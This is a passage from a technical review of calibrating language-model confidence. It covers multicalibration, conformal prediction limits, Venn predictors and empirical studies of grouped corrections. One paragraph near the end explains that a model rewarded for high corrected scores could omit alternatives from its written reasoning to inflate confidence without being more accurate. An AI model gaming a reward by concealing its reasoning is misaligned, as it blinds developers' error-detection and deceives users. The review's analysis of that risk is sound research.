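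The exact theorem excludes at most (*k* + 2)/*α* sizes. At any other size, if the network's loss is within *ε* of the best possible, it is multicalibrated with a tolerance of √(*α* + *ε*). This tolerance applies to a group's share multiplied by its gap, which makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. To limit the gap to 5 points in a group with 20% of the questions, the product must be at most 0.01, so *α* + *ε* can be at most 0.0001. For groups that a 100-node network can recognize, the theorem then allows for more than a million bad sizes. (Błasiok and colleagues also show that a small penalty on size avoids the bad sizes altogether.)

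More importantly, the theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss on the whole population of questions. It doesn't show that the usual training methods get there or how much data they would need. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimization automatically produces fairness. Limited models can also fail completely. In logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, the model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall.

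The theorem also depends on training on actual outcomes. A network that learned the 30% label for every multiplication would agree with its labels in every group and still be 60 points too low on the easy problems. A developer who wants to train on written labels would have to correct them first.

### When two models disagree

Two models can match the figures for the same groups and still give different confidences for many questions. In the example with legal and French questions, one model could give the targets as its confidences, and another could give the possible true accuracies. Both would match the figures for legal questions, French questions and the whole set, but their confidences would differ by 10 points on every question.

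*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses the disagreement between two models to find a new reference class. The first model is more confident than the second on legal questions in French and on questions that are neither legal nor in French. Together these form a group that nobody would have thought to list, but that contains half of all questions. The first model's average confidence on this group is 60% and the second's is 50%, so they can't both be right. If the second column of accuracies is the true one, grading answers from this group gives 50%, and the first model's confidence has to come down by 10 points. On the remaining questions it has to go up by 10 points, after which the two models agree.

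This works in general. Suppose two models differ by more than *ε* on at least a share *ε* of the questions. If we split those questions by which model is more confident, one part must contain at least a share *ε*/2 of all questions. The models' averages on that part differ by more than *ε*, so whatever the true accuracy is, at least one model misses it by more than *ε*/2. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by more than (*ε*/2)³, so the process must end, which happens only when the models agree within *ε* on nearly all questions.

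Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 must end up within 5 points of each other on 95% of questions, with 95% confidence in the result. Their formulas give 800 rounds and, if the data are safely reused, the 34,000 samples mentioned earlier, however complicated the models or questions are. Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. The argument above guarantees only that each round lowers the sum of the two scores by at least about 0.000016. That sum can start as high as 0.2, so the worst case is 12,800 rounds even if every accuracy is measured perfectly.

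This answers part of Roth and Tolbert's own objection to Buchholz, that equally accurate networks often disagree about the same individual. The disagreement shows that at least one network can be improved. But the improved version includes a list of corrections, so it may no longer be the same kind of network, and standard training might not have found it.

However, two forecasters can agree on a probability and both be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. You can't tell the two worlds apart from past weather records, and forecasters who say 50% every day will agree in both. In the second world, a third forecaster who could predict the chosen days would show that the first two were wrong, but until one appears, the procedure has nothing to correct.

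It also doesn't guarantee anything about any particular case. Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree on 99% of people but disagree about someone called Kasey. They can't say what Kasey's true probability is, or which model to believe about him. But because such cases are rare, they suggest sending them to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. A developer could similarly have a person check the questions on which two confidence models still disagree. That wouldn't find the questions on which both models are wrong in the same way.

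## What can be guaranteed for each single question?

Roth and colleagues could make two models agree about nearly everyone, but could not determine Kasey's own probability. Statisticians have asked how much any method can guarantee about a single case without assumptions about where the data come from. Much of their work concerns *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct one.

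### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a developer asks a language model for the years of historical events and wants to turn each answer into a range that contains the true year 90% of the time. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration sample, here 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each question a score for how badly the model's answer fits the truth. Here the score is the number of years by which the model is off.
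3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 12 years.
4. For a new question, output every year within the threshold. If the model answers 1648, the range is 1636 to 1660.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will get wide ranges.

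The 90% is an average over questions, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. If a fifth of the questions are about obscure events, the ranges could reach 90% by being right for every famous event and only half of the obscure ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients and still wrong for everyone under 25. *Conditional coverage* would rule this out by requiring the promised rate for each individual input.

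Language models have the same problem. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard conformal methods missed the target rate within categories of prompts, even though they met it on average.

### Why no method can promise this for every question

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no method can give useful conditional coverage when the sample is finite, the guarantee must hold for every data distribution, and the exact input has zero probability of occurring again. Under these conditions, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each input must give an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time when the answer is a number. When the outcome is "right" or "wrong", the prediction set must include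 "right" at least 90% of the time and "wrong" at least 90% of the time.

Vovk's proof for the second case goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that for some region of questions, the method leaves out "wrong" more than 10% of the time.
2. Pick a part of that region so small that the sample almost certainly contains no question from it.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in this small part, where every answer is wrong.
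4. The method sees the same data in both worlds, so it still leaves out "wrong" too often. In the second world this breaks the promise.

Step 2 fails if the same question keeps coming up. Vovk points out that a method could then ignore all other questions and use only the earlier results on this one.

A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups. Barber and colleagues consider guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the cases. A crude way to do this is to aim for 99.5% coverage on average. The ranges then miss only 0.5% of all cases, and even if those all fall in one group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate is 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, this makes the ranges 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, or 78% wider if the guarantee extends to groups as small as 1% of the cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can provide the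 guarantee with a shorter average range, apart from variants of this one that sometimes return an empty set.

A promise for every group is difficult because it covers groups that nobody could recognize. The proof uses an imagined world in which cases come only from a very long list, drawn in advance from the original world along with their outcomes. In the imagined world, the cases with unusually extreme outcomes are a set of inputs on the list. If they make up 10% of it, the promise applies to them, so the ranges must contain their outcomes 95% of the time. But *n* draws from a list of *M* cases include a repeat with probability at most *n*²/*M*, which is tiny for a long list. Without a repeat, the draws look the same as draws from the original world, so the method's ranges must be just as wide in that world. A promise for every group therefore includes groups chosen by looking at outcomes,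 which Dawid's standard for good forecasts excluded.

### An interval for one question's probability

These theorems are about sets of answers. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) is much closer to confidence targets. It studies intervals meant to contain the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for a given input. For a language model, this would be the probability that it answers a given question correctly. A 90% interval only has to contain the true probability for 90% of questions on average, which is a mild requirement. Barber proves that if inputs never repeat, such intervals can't shrink to a point however much data there is, unless nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

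The reason is the same as in Roth and colleagues' example of two worlds of rain. With one grade per question, we can't distinguish a world where every question has a 50% chance of a right answer from one where coin tosses fixed the results in advance, so that every probability is 0 or 1. A method that works in the second world has to include the fixed result 90% of the time, so in the first world its intervals must include the actual grade, 0 or 1, just as often, which a narrow interval around 50% never does.

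Barber's formula gives the smallest possible average length at any sample size.

| True probability of a right answer | Average length of a 90% interval, at least |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 90 points |
| 15% for every question | 67 points |
| 90% for every question | 50 points |
| 99% for every question | 5 points |
| 90% for a fifth of questions, 15% for the rest | 63 points |

The last row has the same accuracies as the thousand multiplications, but its questions never repeat. In the first row, the best a method can do is output "0 to 100%" nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

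What this means for a language model depends on how it produces its answers. With deterministic decoding, the second world is the real one, because the question determines whether the answer is right. With random sampling, a developer can repeat any question at will. A hundred attempts at 47 × 83 would give the model's accuracy on it with a standard error of at most 5 points, so the theorem is no obstacle to the repeated-samples reading of probability. It limits what grades on *other* questions can prove about this one. (This application to decoding is an inference from the theorem, which isn't about language models.)

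### How much repetition is enough?

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) analyzes the case where inputs repeat occasionally. Let *M* be the number of distinct inputs needed to account for most of the data, and *n* the number of graded examples. Useful intervals are possible only when *M* is well below *n*², and their shortest possible length is then proportional to *M*^(1/4)/*n*^(1/2). Quadrupling the number of graded examples halves this length, and making the pool of questions 16 times as large doubles it.

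This works even when most of the questions never appear in the sample. The developer starts with a guess at every question's probability, perhaps from a trained model, and looks at the questions that came up twice. For each of these, the developer subtracts the guess from both grades and multiplies the two differences. If the two grades are independent given the question's probability, the product equals the guess's squared error on average.

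Pairs of grades can distinguish the two worlds above, even though single grades can't. Suppose the guess is always 50%. If the chances really are 50%, the product is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so the estimated error is zero. If someone fixed the results in advance, the two grades always match and the product is always +0.25, so the estimated error is 50 points.

There are 8,100 multiplications with two-digit factors, so 1,000 random draws would contain about 62 pairs of identical questions. A million grades could in principle support intervals for a pool of well under a trillion questions. A fixed exam has far fewer questions than that, but a pool of long free-form prompts may not. Knowing how often each question comes up doesn't help, because Lee and Barber's lower limit stays the same.

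A similar difficulty arises when answers can earn partial marks. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, bounding the median outcome for one input is as hard as bounding the next outcome.

### What assumptions can buy

Researchers usually assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities. Barber notes that if the probability changes gradually across inputs described by *d* numbers, averaging over nearby cases gives an error that shrinks like *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)). With ten numbers per question, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a coverage bound at a single input under conditions that need to hold only near that input.

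Similarity between questions is hard to define, though. The problem 50 × 83 is numerically close to 47 × 83, but its first factor is a multiple of ten, which makes it much easier for the model in our example. A developer who assumes that accuracy changes smoothly between them would get a narrow interval that misses the model's true accuracy.

### Promises for groups

Without such assumptions, a developer can still make guarantees about groups chosen in advance. *Mondrian* conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each category. In the history example, famous events might get a threshold of 5 years and obscure ones a threshold of 40. Lei and Wasserman explain that their theorem does not apply here because each category has positive probability, so repeated observations from it are available even when no single input repeats.

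Vovk tried this on a spam filter with a promised error rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the average error rate over eight random splits of the data was 3.6% for ordinary email and 9.1% for spam. With separate thresholds, it was about 5% for both. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 examples. At 90% coverage, a category with fewer than nine calibration questions has no threshold. The range then contains every possible year, so users can see that the category is too small, which they can't see with plain group labelling.

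Mondrian categories can't overlap, but *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) allows groups that do. Conditional coverage is equivalent to correct coverage under every possible reweighting of the inputs. The paper requires correct coverage only under a chosen family of reweightings, such as those built from a list of groups. With groups, the threshold is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the question belongs to. The method fits these adjustments by quantile regression, which estimates a high percentile of the scores instead of their average. It includes the new question in the fit by trying possible scores for it, so that the rank argument still works.

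With a target of 90%, every listed group gets at least 90% coverage. If the scores have no ties, the excess is at most the number of groups divided by the product of *n* + 1 and the group's share of the questions, where *n* is the number of calibration questions. For 20 groups, 10,000 calibration questions and a group containing 5% of the questions, coverage is between 90% and 94%. With only 1,000 calibration questions, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it is no use.

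The guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of questions. If "easy" and "hard" are the listed groups, coverage holds whether 20% or 60% of the questions are easy, as long as the questions within each type stay the same. But the family has to be small. If it has more adjustable numbers than there are calibration questions, the unpenalized method always outputs every possible answer. Barber and colleagues similarly find that their own compromise is achievable when the collection of groups is simple enough relative to the data.

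Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined these compromises. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a different proof that conditional coverage is impossible. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes two main ways to get closer to it, by improving the score or by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new one. Both keep the average guarantee, but they achieve conditional coverage only approximately or in the limit of infinite data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) relaxes the goal by controlling an overall measure of the coverage errors instead of each one. For language models, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) builds on the work of Gibbs and colleagues to set thresholds that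 depend on features of the prompt, because a single threshold can give easy prompts more coverage than the target and hard ones less.

Even the average guarantee limits how many questions can have a high miss rate. If the average miss rate is 5%, at most a tenth of questions can have a miss rate of 50% or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) studies bounds that start from the average guarantee. Such bounds limit how many questions have high miss rates but don't identify which ones.

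### Venn predictors

A *Venn predictor* is the method most similar to group labelling because it outputs probabilities instead of sets of answers. Suppose a new question belongs to a category with 19 graded answers, of which 17 are right. The predictor adds the new question to the category and calculates the accuracy twice, first assuming the new answer is wrong (17/20) and then assuming it is right (18/20). It outputs both results, 85% and 90%.

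One of the two numbers uses the true grade, but we don't yet know which. That number is perfectly calibrated, because the new question is equally likely to be any of the 20. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains that the guarantee depends on giving more than one probability, and that a large gap between them is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. For example, with two right answers out of two, the pair is 67% and 100%.

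*Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) introduced the method of the same name, which forms the categories from the model's own confidence. It uses isotonic regression, which fits accuracy as a step function that never falls as confidence rises. The method runs this regression once for each of the two assumed grades (*Random Forest Calibration*, 2025). The gap between the two results narrows quickly as the calibration sample grows (*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

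The pair is guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) correctly states, but it may not contain the question's own probability. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability". In the multiplication example, if all 1,000 problems form one category with 300 right answers, the pair is 300/1,001 and 301/1,001, or about 29.97% and 30.07%. A flat 30% prediction is calibrated for this category, even though the interval is far from both the 90% accuracy on easy problems and the 15% on hard ones.

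### From coverage to confidence labels

In conformal prediction, the developer chooses one coverage rate, such as 90%, and the set of answers changes from question to question, whereas in confidence training the answer is given and the probability changes. A conformal set for "right or wrong" is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence label. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, even someone who knew this would usually have to include both outcomes in the set to reach 90% coverage.

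The theorems about sets therefore support only an analogy and don't prove that confidence labels must be inaccurate. The compromise for groups applies more directly, because Gibbs and colleagues' condition is multiaccuracy applied to coverage, and multicalibration is the matching compromise for probabilities.

Barber's theorem applies to labels, but it limits what a developer can certify, not how good the labels can be. A network trained on individual grades may come close to the right number for each question, but the developer can't prove this from the grades without repeats or assumptions. Developers can still compare two sets of labels by their Brier scores on held-out answers, because those scores are averages.

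Could the target be an interval instead of a single number? A model could learn to write "85% to 90%", but the developer would have to decide what the width means. If it is meant to express doubt about the question's own probability, one grade per question can't teach it. The world of 50% chances and the world of fixed results produce the same grades, so any score based on the stated interval and a single grade has the same average in both. It can't reward a narrow interval in the first world and a wide one in the second. (This is an extension of Barber's argument to training, not a published experiment.)

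A width that describes the evidence behind a group's accuracy is easier to justify. One option is the Venn pair, which a developer can compute from just the number of right answers and the size of the group, even when a hospital releases only totals. Conformal thresholds wouldn't work there, because they require a score for each calibration question. If the Venn pair is wide, the developer could merge a small group with a larger one before training.

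Users who have to act generally need a single number. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out that probabilities are easy to combine with the losses and gains from a decision, and gives ways to merge the pair into one probability. A common formula divides the higher number by one plus the gap between the two. For 85% and 90%, this gives 0.9/1.05, or about 86%. For the group with two right answers out of two, it gives 75%.

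## Which groupings have improved confidence scores for language models?

Researchers who test groupings usually leave the language model unchanged. They collect its answers, with a confidence score and a grade for each, then fit a correction to the scores on part of the data and test it on the rest.

Raw scores are often so overconfident that almost any correction improves them. To show that the groups help, researchers need a grouped correction that beats a single correction applied to all questions.

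### What one correction for all questions can do

Platt scaling, a standard method, converts each raw score into a probability of being right by fitting an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, from 0.568 to 0.008 on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

Fitting a curve to a model's raw confidence scores usually can't improve the ranking of its answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted curve rose with the raw score in all 22 combinations of model and task. A rising curve leaves the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

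Correcting confidence scores separately for each group of questions can change how answers rank by confidence. If a model states 95% for both an easy multiplication and a hard one, a grouped correction can change the scores to 90% and 15%, while a single curve must give both the same corrected score.

### Grouping questions by subject

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) formed groups in two ways. The first method converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar questions. The second method used a language model to sort the questions into overlapping categories, such as "Algebra" and "Common Misconceptions".

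They tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions. The raw score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four models, with the clusters as groups.

| Questions | Raw | Single curve | Multiaccuracy | Multicalibration, original | Multicalibration, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
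| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The single curve, which is similar to Platt scaling, achieves nearly all of the improvement. Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the grouped methods are superior, but the best of them never beats the single curve by more than 0.005.

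On MathQA, the corrected scores seem to contain no useful information about individual answers. With the single curve and both of the better grouped methods, 77.8% of the scores are on the correct side of 50%, as would happen if the models got 22.2% of the questions right and every corrected score was below 50%. Stating 22.2% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.222 × 0.778, which is also 0.173.

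The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than the single curve on all six sets. It repeatedly corrects the confidence scores of answers in one group at one confidence level, and it may fit noise when there are few such answers. The modified version corrects the scores of all answers in a group above or below some confidence level, and stops when performance on separate answers no longer improves. When each change was tested separately, correcting more answers at a time accounted for most of the difference between the two versions.

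The groups helped a little more with calibration within subjects. In all 16 subject areas of MMLU, a broad exam, the modified algorithm with model-written categories was better calibrated than the single curve, though often only slightly. For law, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 36 points for the raw scores, 10 after the single curve and 9 after the grouped correction. For security, it was 39, 19 and 15 points. For "Miscellaneous" questions, both corrections made calibration slightly worse.

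### Separate corrections for small cells

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem as Emily's case, that a model calibrated on average may not be calibrated for the questions one user asks.

The researchers partition question-answer pairs into groups. An algorithm embeds each question together with its answer, then repeatedly splits the data in two until each group contains similar pairs. Each group then gets its own correction. In one version, the researchers use partial pooling to fit a curve for each group before making the correction.

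They tested this on confidence that Mistral and Gemma stated in words or numbers, using five sets of questions. The table shows the results on MMLU for one way of asking for confidence. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within each cell and confidence level.

| Correction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Platt scaling, no cells | 0.258 | 0.228 |
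| Cells, separately | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Cells, with partial pooling | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Partial pooling improved on separate estimates for both models, as the theory predicts. The comparison with Platt scaling is less fair, because error is measured in the cells that the grouped methods were designed to correct. Platt scaling still achieved about 80% of the total reduction in error without using any cells.

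Manggala and colleagues also argue that their scores are better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For each confidence threshold between 0 and 1, they calculate the accuracy of all answers above it, then average the results. But Platt scaling lowered this average from 0.255 to 0.126 for Mistral, even though it can't change the ranking as long as its curve rises. The average therefore depends on how high the scores are as well as on their order, and isn't good evidence of better ranking.

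The method also needs many graded answers. With 5,000 answers in total, the researchers recommend about 400 per confidence level to guarantee an error of at most 10 points at every level in every cell. That allows only about 12 levels across all cells combined.

### Grouping answers by how the model reasoned

Grouping answers by subject puts the model's guesses together with answers it was sure of. Fedorova and colleagues therefore add groups based on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In their computer-security example, the model was 75% accurate overall, with an average confidence of 76%, but it was 50.0% accurate on the 34 answers where its reasoning had considered several plausible options and 90.6% accurate on the other 53. Stating 75% for all 87 answers would give a Brier score of 0.189, while stating 50% for the first group and 91% for the second would improve it to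 0.150.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions and worked as follows:

1. The model reasons in writing and answers each question. In a separate call, it judges whether its answer is true, and the probability of "True" is the raw score.
2. A clustering algorithm forms between 27 and 42 overlapping topic groups per set.
3. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, reads only the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. For example, does it express uncertainty, retract an earlier claim, or check a key step in another way? Each question defines a group.
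4. The multicalibration algorithm corrects the raw scores using the topic groups, the reasoning groups or both.

The table shows Brier scores on held-out answers. The row for overall accuracy isn't in the paper but is calculated from the accuracies it reports (83%, 75%, 62% and 21%).

| Confidence | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
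| Overall accuracy, for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Correction without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 11.3%, 15.0%, 12.4% and 4.5% on the four datasets. On every dataset except PopQA, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone, and adding topic groups to them made little difference.

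The ungrouped correction is much better than the raw score, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro it barely beats stating the overall accuracy every time. It corrects the average confidence but hardly improves how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, topic groups beat stating the overall accuracy by 0.012, and both kinds of group together beat it by 0.027. This is much stronger evidence for grouping than Detommaso and colleagues' results. Topic groups also helped more here, but the reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, clusters and ungrouped corrections.

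The reasoning groups can also correct errors within topics without topic labels. In six MMLU topics the paper examines, the ungrouped correction was too confident when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and not confident enough when it didn't, so adjusting for expressed uncertainty helps in all six. On all four sets, correcting for reasoning alone left smaller calibration errors within topics than the ungrouped correction, both on average and in the worst topic.

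Several checks support the main result:

- **A smaller labeller.** When Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions about the reasoning, adding its groups still improved on topics alone on all four sets, but by less. On MMLU the score fell from 0.127 to 0.124, compared with 0.112 for Gemma4-31B.
- **No labeller.** Groups based on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however" gave about 60% of the improvement on three sets, and about a fifth on PopQA.
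- **Another algorithm.** Detommaso and colleagues' modified algorithm gave similar improvements.

The researchers also fitted each correction on one question set and tested it on another. Grouping by both topic and reasoning beat grouping by topic alone in all twelve combinations, and grouping by reasoning alone did best in eleven. But a correction can also make confidence scores worse on new questions. When the researchers fitted the correction that uses both groupings on PopQA and applied it to MMLU, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 for the raw scores to 0.269. The model answers only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, so the correction lowered confidence far too much for MMLU.

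### When does an extra group help?

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for putting a group on the list. A group, such as medical questions, is *externally important* if users need the confidence to be right within it. A group is *internally important* if it reveals errors that the other groups miss. For example, whether the model wrote "perhaps" can help predict whether the answer is right, even if users don't care about the word.

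They call a new group internally important if, at some point during the correction, correcting it is worth more than correcting any existing group, or if it is still miscalibrated after the algorithm has corrected the existing groups. They prove that adding a group can lower the Brier score only if the group meets one of these conditions.

One of their examples has three equally common types of question, here called A, B and C. The listed groups are "A or C" and "B".

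| Type | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected | Corrected with A as an extra group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model is far too cautious on A and somewhat overconfident on C. Across the two types together, accuracy is 50% and confidence is 20%, a gap the example's loose tolerance allows. A strict tolerance would move confidence on both types to 50%, which is wrong for each. Listing A separately reveals the error and lowers the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.013.

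Another of their examples shows that internal importance doesn't guarantee an improvement. The true accuracies of A, B and C are now 100%, 0% and 60%, and the raw scores are 20%, 80% and 20%. If "A or B" is the only listed group, the algorithm corrects A to 100% and B to 0% but leaves C at 20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.133.

Now suppose the developer adds the group of all questions. The algorithm always makes the most valuable correction first. A and C have the same raw score, 20%, and 80% of their answers are right, so raising both to 80% is more valuable than fixing A or B alone. After this step, all three types have a confidence of 80%. The algorithm selects answers by group and current confidence, so it can no longer separate A from B. The remaining gaps are within the tolerance, so it stops with a Brier score of 0.32. The final scores are better than the raw scores but much worse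 than they would have been without the extra group.

A developer may not have to list every group that matters. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) studies language model judges, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges can favor longer answers or answers from their own model family, and the paper treats each bias as miscalibration on a group. It proves that a correction based on embeddings can limit the bias in an unlisted group if the embeddings capture either the pattern of errors or group membership well enough. Listing the group removes the error that comes from gaps in the embeddings.

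### When the groups aren't worth it

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and looked at the calibration error in the group with the highest error.

They found no statistically significant improvement for neural networks trained on tabular data. Networks that were calibrated overall also tended to be calibrated within the groups, which is consistent with Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about minimizing squared error. Models that started out badly calibrated did improve, but isotonic regression without groups often did nearly as well.

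The results on text were mixed. The table compares two text classifiers.

| Worst-group calibration error | Toxic comments (DistilBERT) | Product reviews (ResNet-56) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression, no groups | 0.032 | 0.078 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.043 | 0.047 |

Grouping clearly helped on the product reviews, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. On the toxic comments, the ungrouped correction did better than the grouped one, even in the worst group.

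Grouped corrections also use up data that could have trained the model. On one dataset, Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration in the worst group by reserving 40% of the training data for the correction, but this lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with reserving 10%, which gave the best accuracy. On another dataset, the original algorithm produced identical results for six different kinds of model, with an accuracy of 83.5% compared with 86.4% for an uncorrected neural network. This is probably because the chosen setting gave all the data to the correction and left none for training the models.

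These classifiers learned from individual outcomes, so they often start out well calibrated. A language model's stated confidence usually doesn't, so there is more error to correct. The correction also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it can't make them less accurate. But the developer still has to set aside graded answers, and Hansen and colleagues' comparison with isotonic regression still applies.

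Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, examine whether the correction justifies the data it needs. They attribute part of the difficulty to the usual algorithms rounding all scores into bins at every step, which leaves few examples in each bin. They analyze a method that passes the previous score to the next step as an extra input and rounds only once, at the end. This method doesn't necessarily need less data, because each step has to learn a more complex function.

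### Can corrected scores serve as training targets?

A developer could use each answer's corrected score, a number between 0 and 1, as a confidence target in training. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) does this without groups. It measures how often each answer appears when the model answers a question repeatedly, corrects these frequencies with a single isotonic regression, and trains the model to state the results. No published study appears to have trained a model on scores corrected by group. Detommaso, Manggala and Fedorova and their colleagues all leave the language model unchanged.

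The following assessment is therefore an inference from their results. Grouped scores are attractive as labels partly because they can differ between answers within a topic, unlike the topic's accuracy. Also, after fitting the correction on a few thousand graded answers, the developer can use it to label any number of ungraded ones, since it needs only the raw score and the groups. The new questions should come from the same source as the graded ones, or the labels could be as wrong as the PopQA correction was on MMLU. If the developer also labels the graded answers, they should derive the correction for each from other answers to avoid fitting noise.

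The model must also have access to whatever distinguishes the labels when it states its confidence. In the computer-security example, a model that states its confidence after reasoning could learn to report 50% when it has considered several plausible answers and 91% otherwise. A model that states its confidence before reasoning would have much less information. If it couldn't predict which kind of reasoning would follow, it would learn to report the average, 75%.

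Fedorova and colleagues never use their corrected scores as a reward or training signal, so that the model has no incentive to manipulate its reasoning. If a developer used reinforcement learning to reward high corrected scores, for example, the model could raise its score from 50% to 91% by not writing down the alternatives it considered, without getting any more answers right. The reasoning would then no longer be a useful sign of errors, and the correction would stop working.

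Fine-tuning on written labels carries less of this risk. The label is fixed before training, and if only the confidence number counts towards the loss, training doesn't directly reward changes to the reasoning. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the number, so the reasoning could still change as a side effect. The developer would need to grade new answers after training to check that each reasoning group still has the accuracy used to set its label.

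## How have targets been built question by question?

A developer can also build a separate target for each question, usually by asking the model the same question several times. Suppose a model answers 47 × 83 ten times. It gives the wrong answer, 3,891, in six runs and the right answer, 3,901, in four. Researchers have used four methods, which treat 3,891 differently.

| Method | Answers per question | What someone grades | Reference class | Target for 3,891 |
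|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 10 | All ten answers | Repeated answers to this question | 40% |
| Raw consistency | 10 | Nothing | None for correctness | 60% |
| Accuracy at the same consistency | 10 | The commonest answer to each question | Questions with the same consistency | 25% |
| Single grade | 1 | That answer | Answers the network can't tell apart | A grade of 0 |

(The 25% assumes that the model is right on a quarter of the questions where its commonest answer appears six times out of ten.)

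### Grading every repeated answer

An early example is *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), which trained Llama 2 to decline questions it couldn't answer. For each of 8,000 trivia questions, the researchers took ten responses from the model and called the share of correct ones the model's expected accuracy. If at least one response was right, the training example combined a correct response with a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident". Otherwise the example was a refusal. They tested when the trained model refused to answer, but considered the calibration of its percentages out of scope.

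Another version of their method used all ten responses as separate examples, without calculating the share, and replaced the wrong ones with refusals. A question with nine right answers therefore appeared nine times with an answer and once with a refusal. This version scored slightly higher on their measure of well-placed refusals (75.9 against 74.4), but it also had ten times as many examples.

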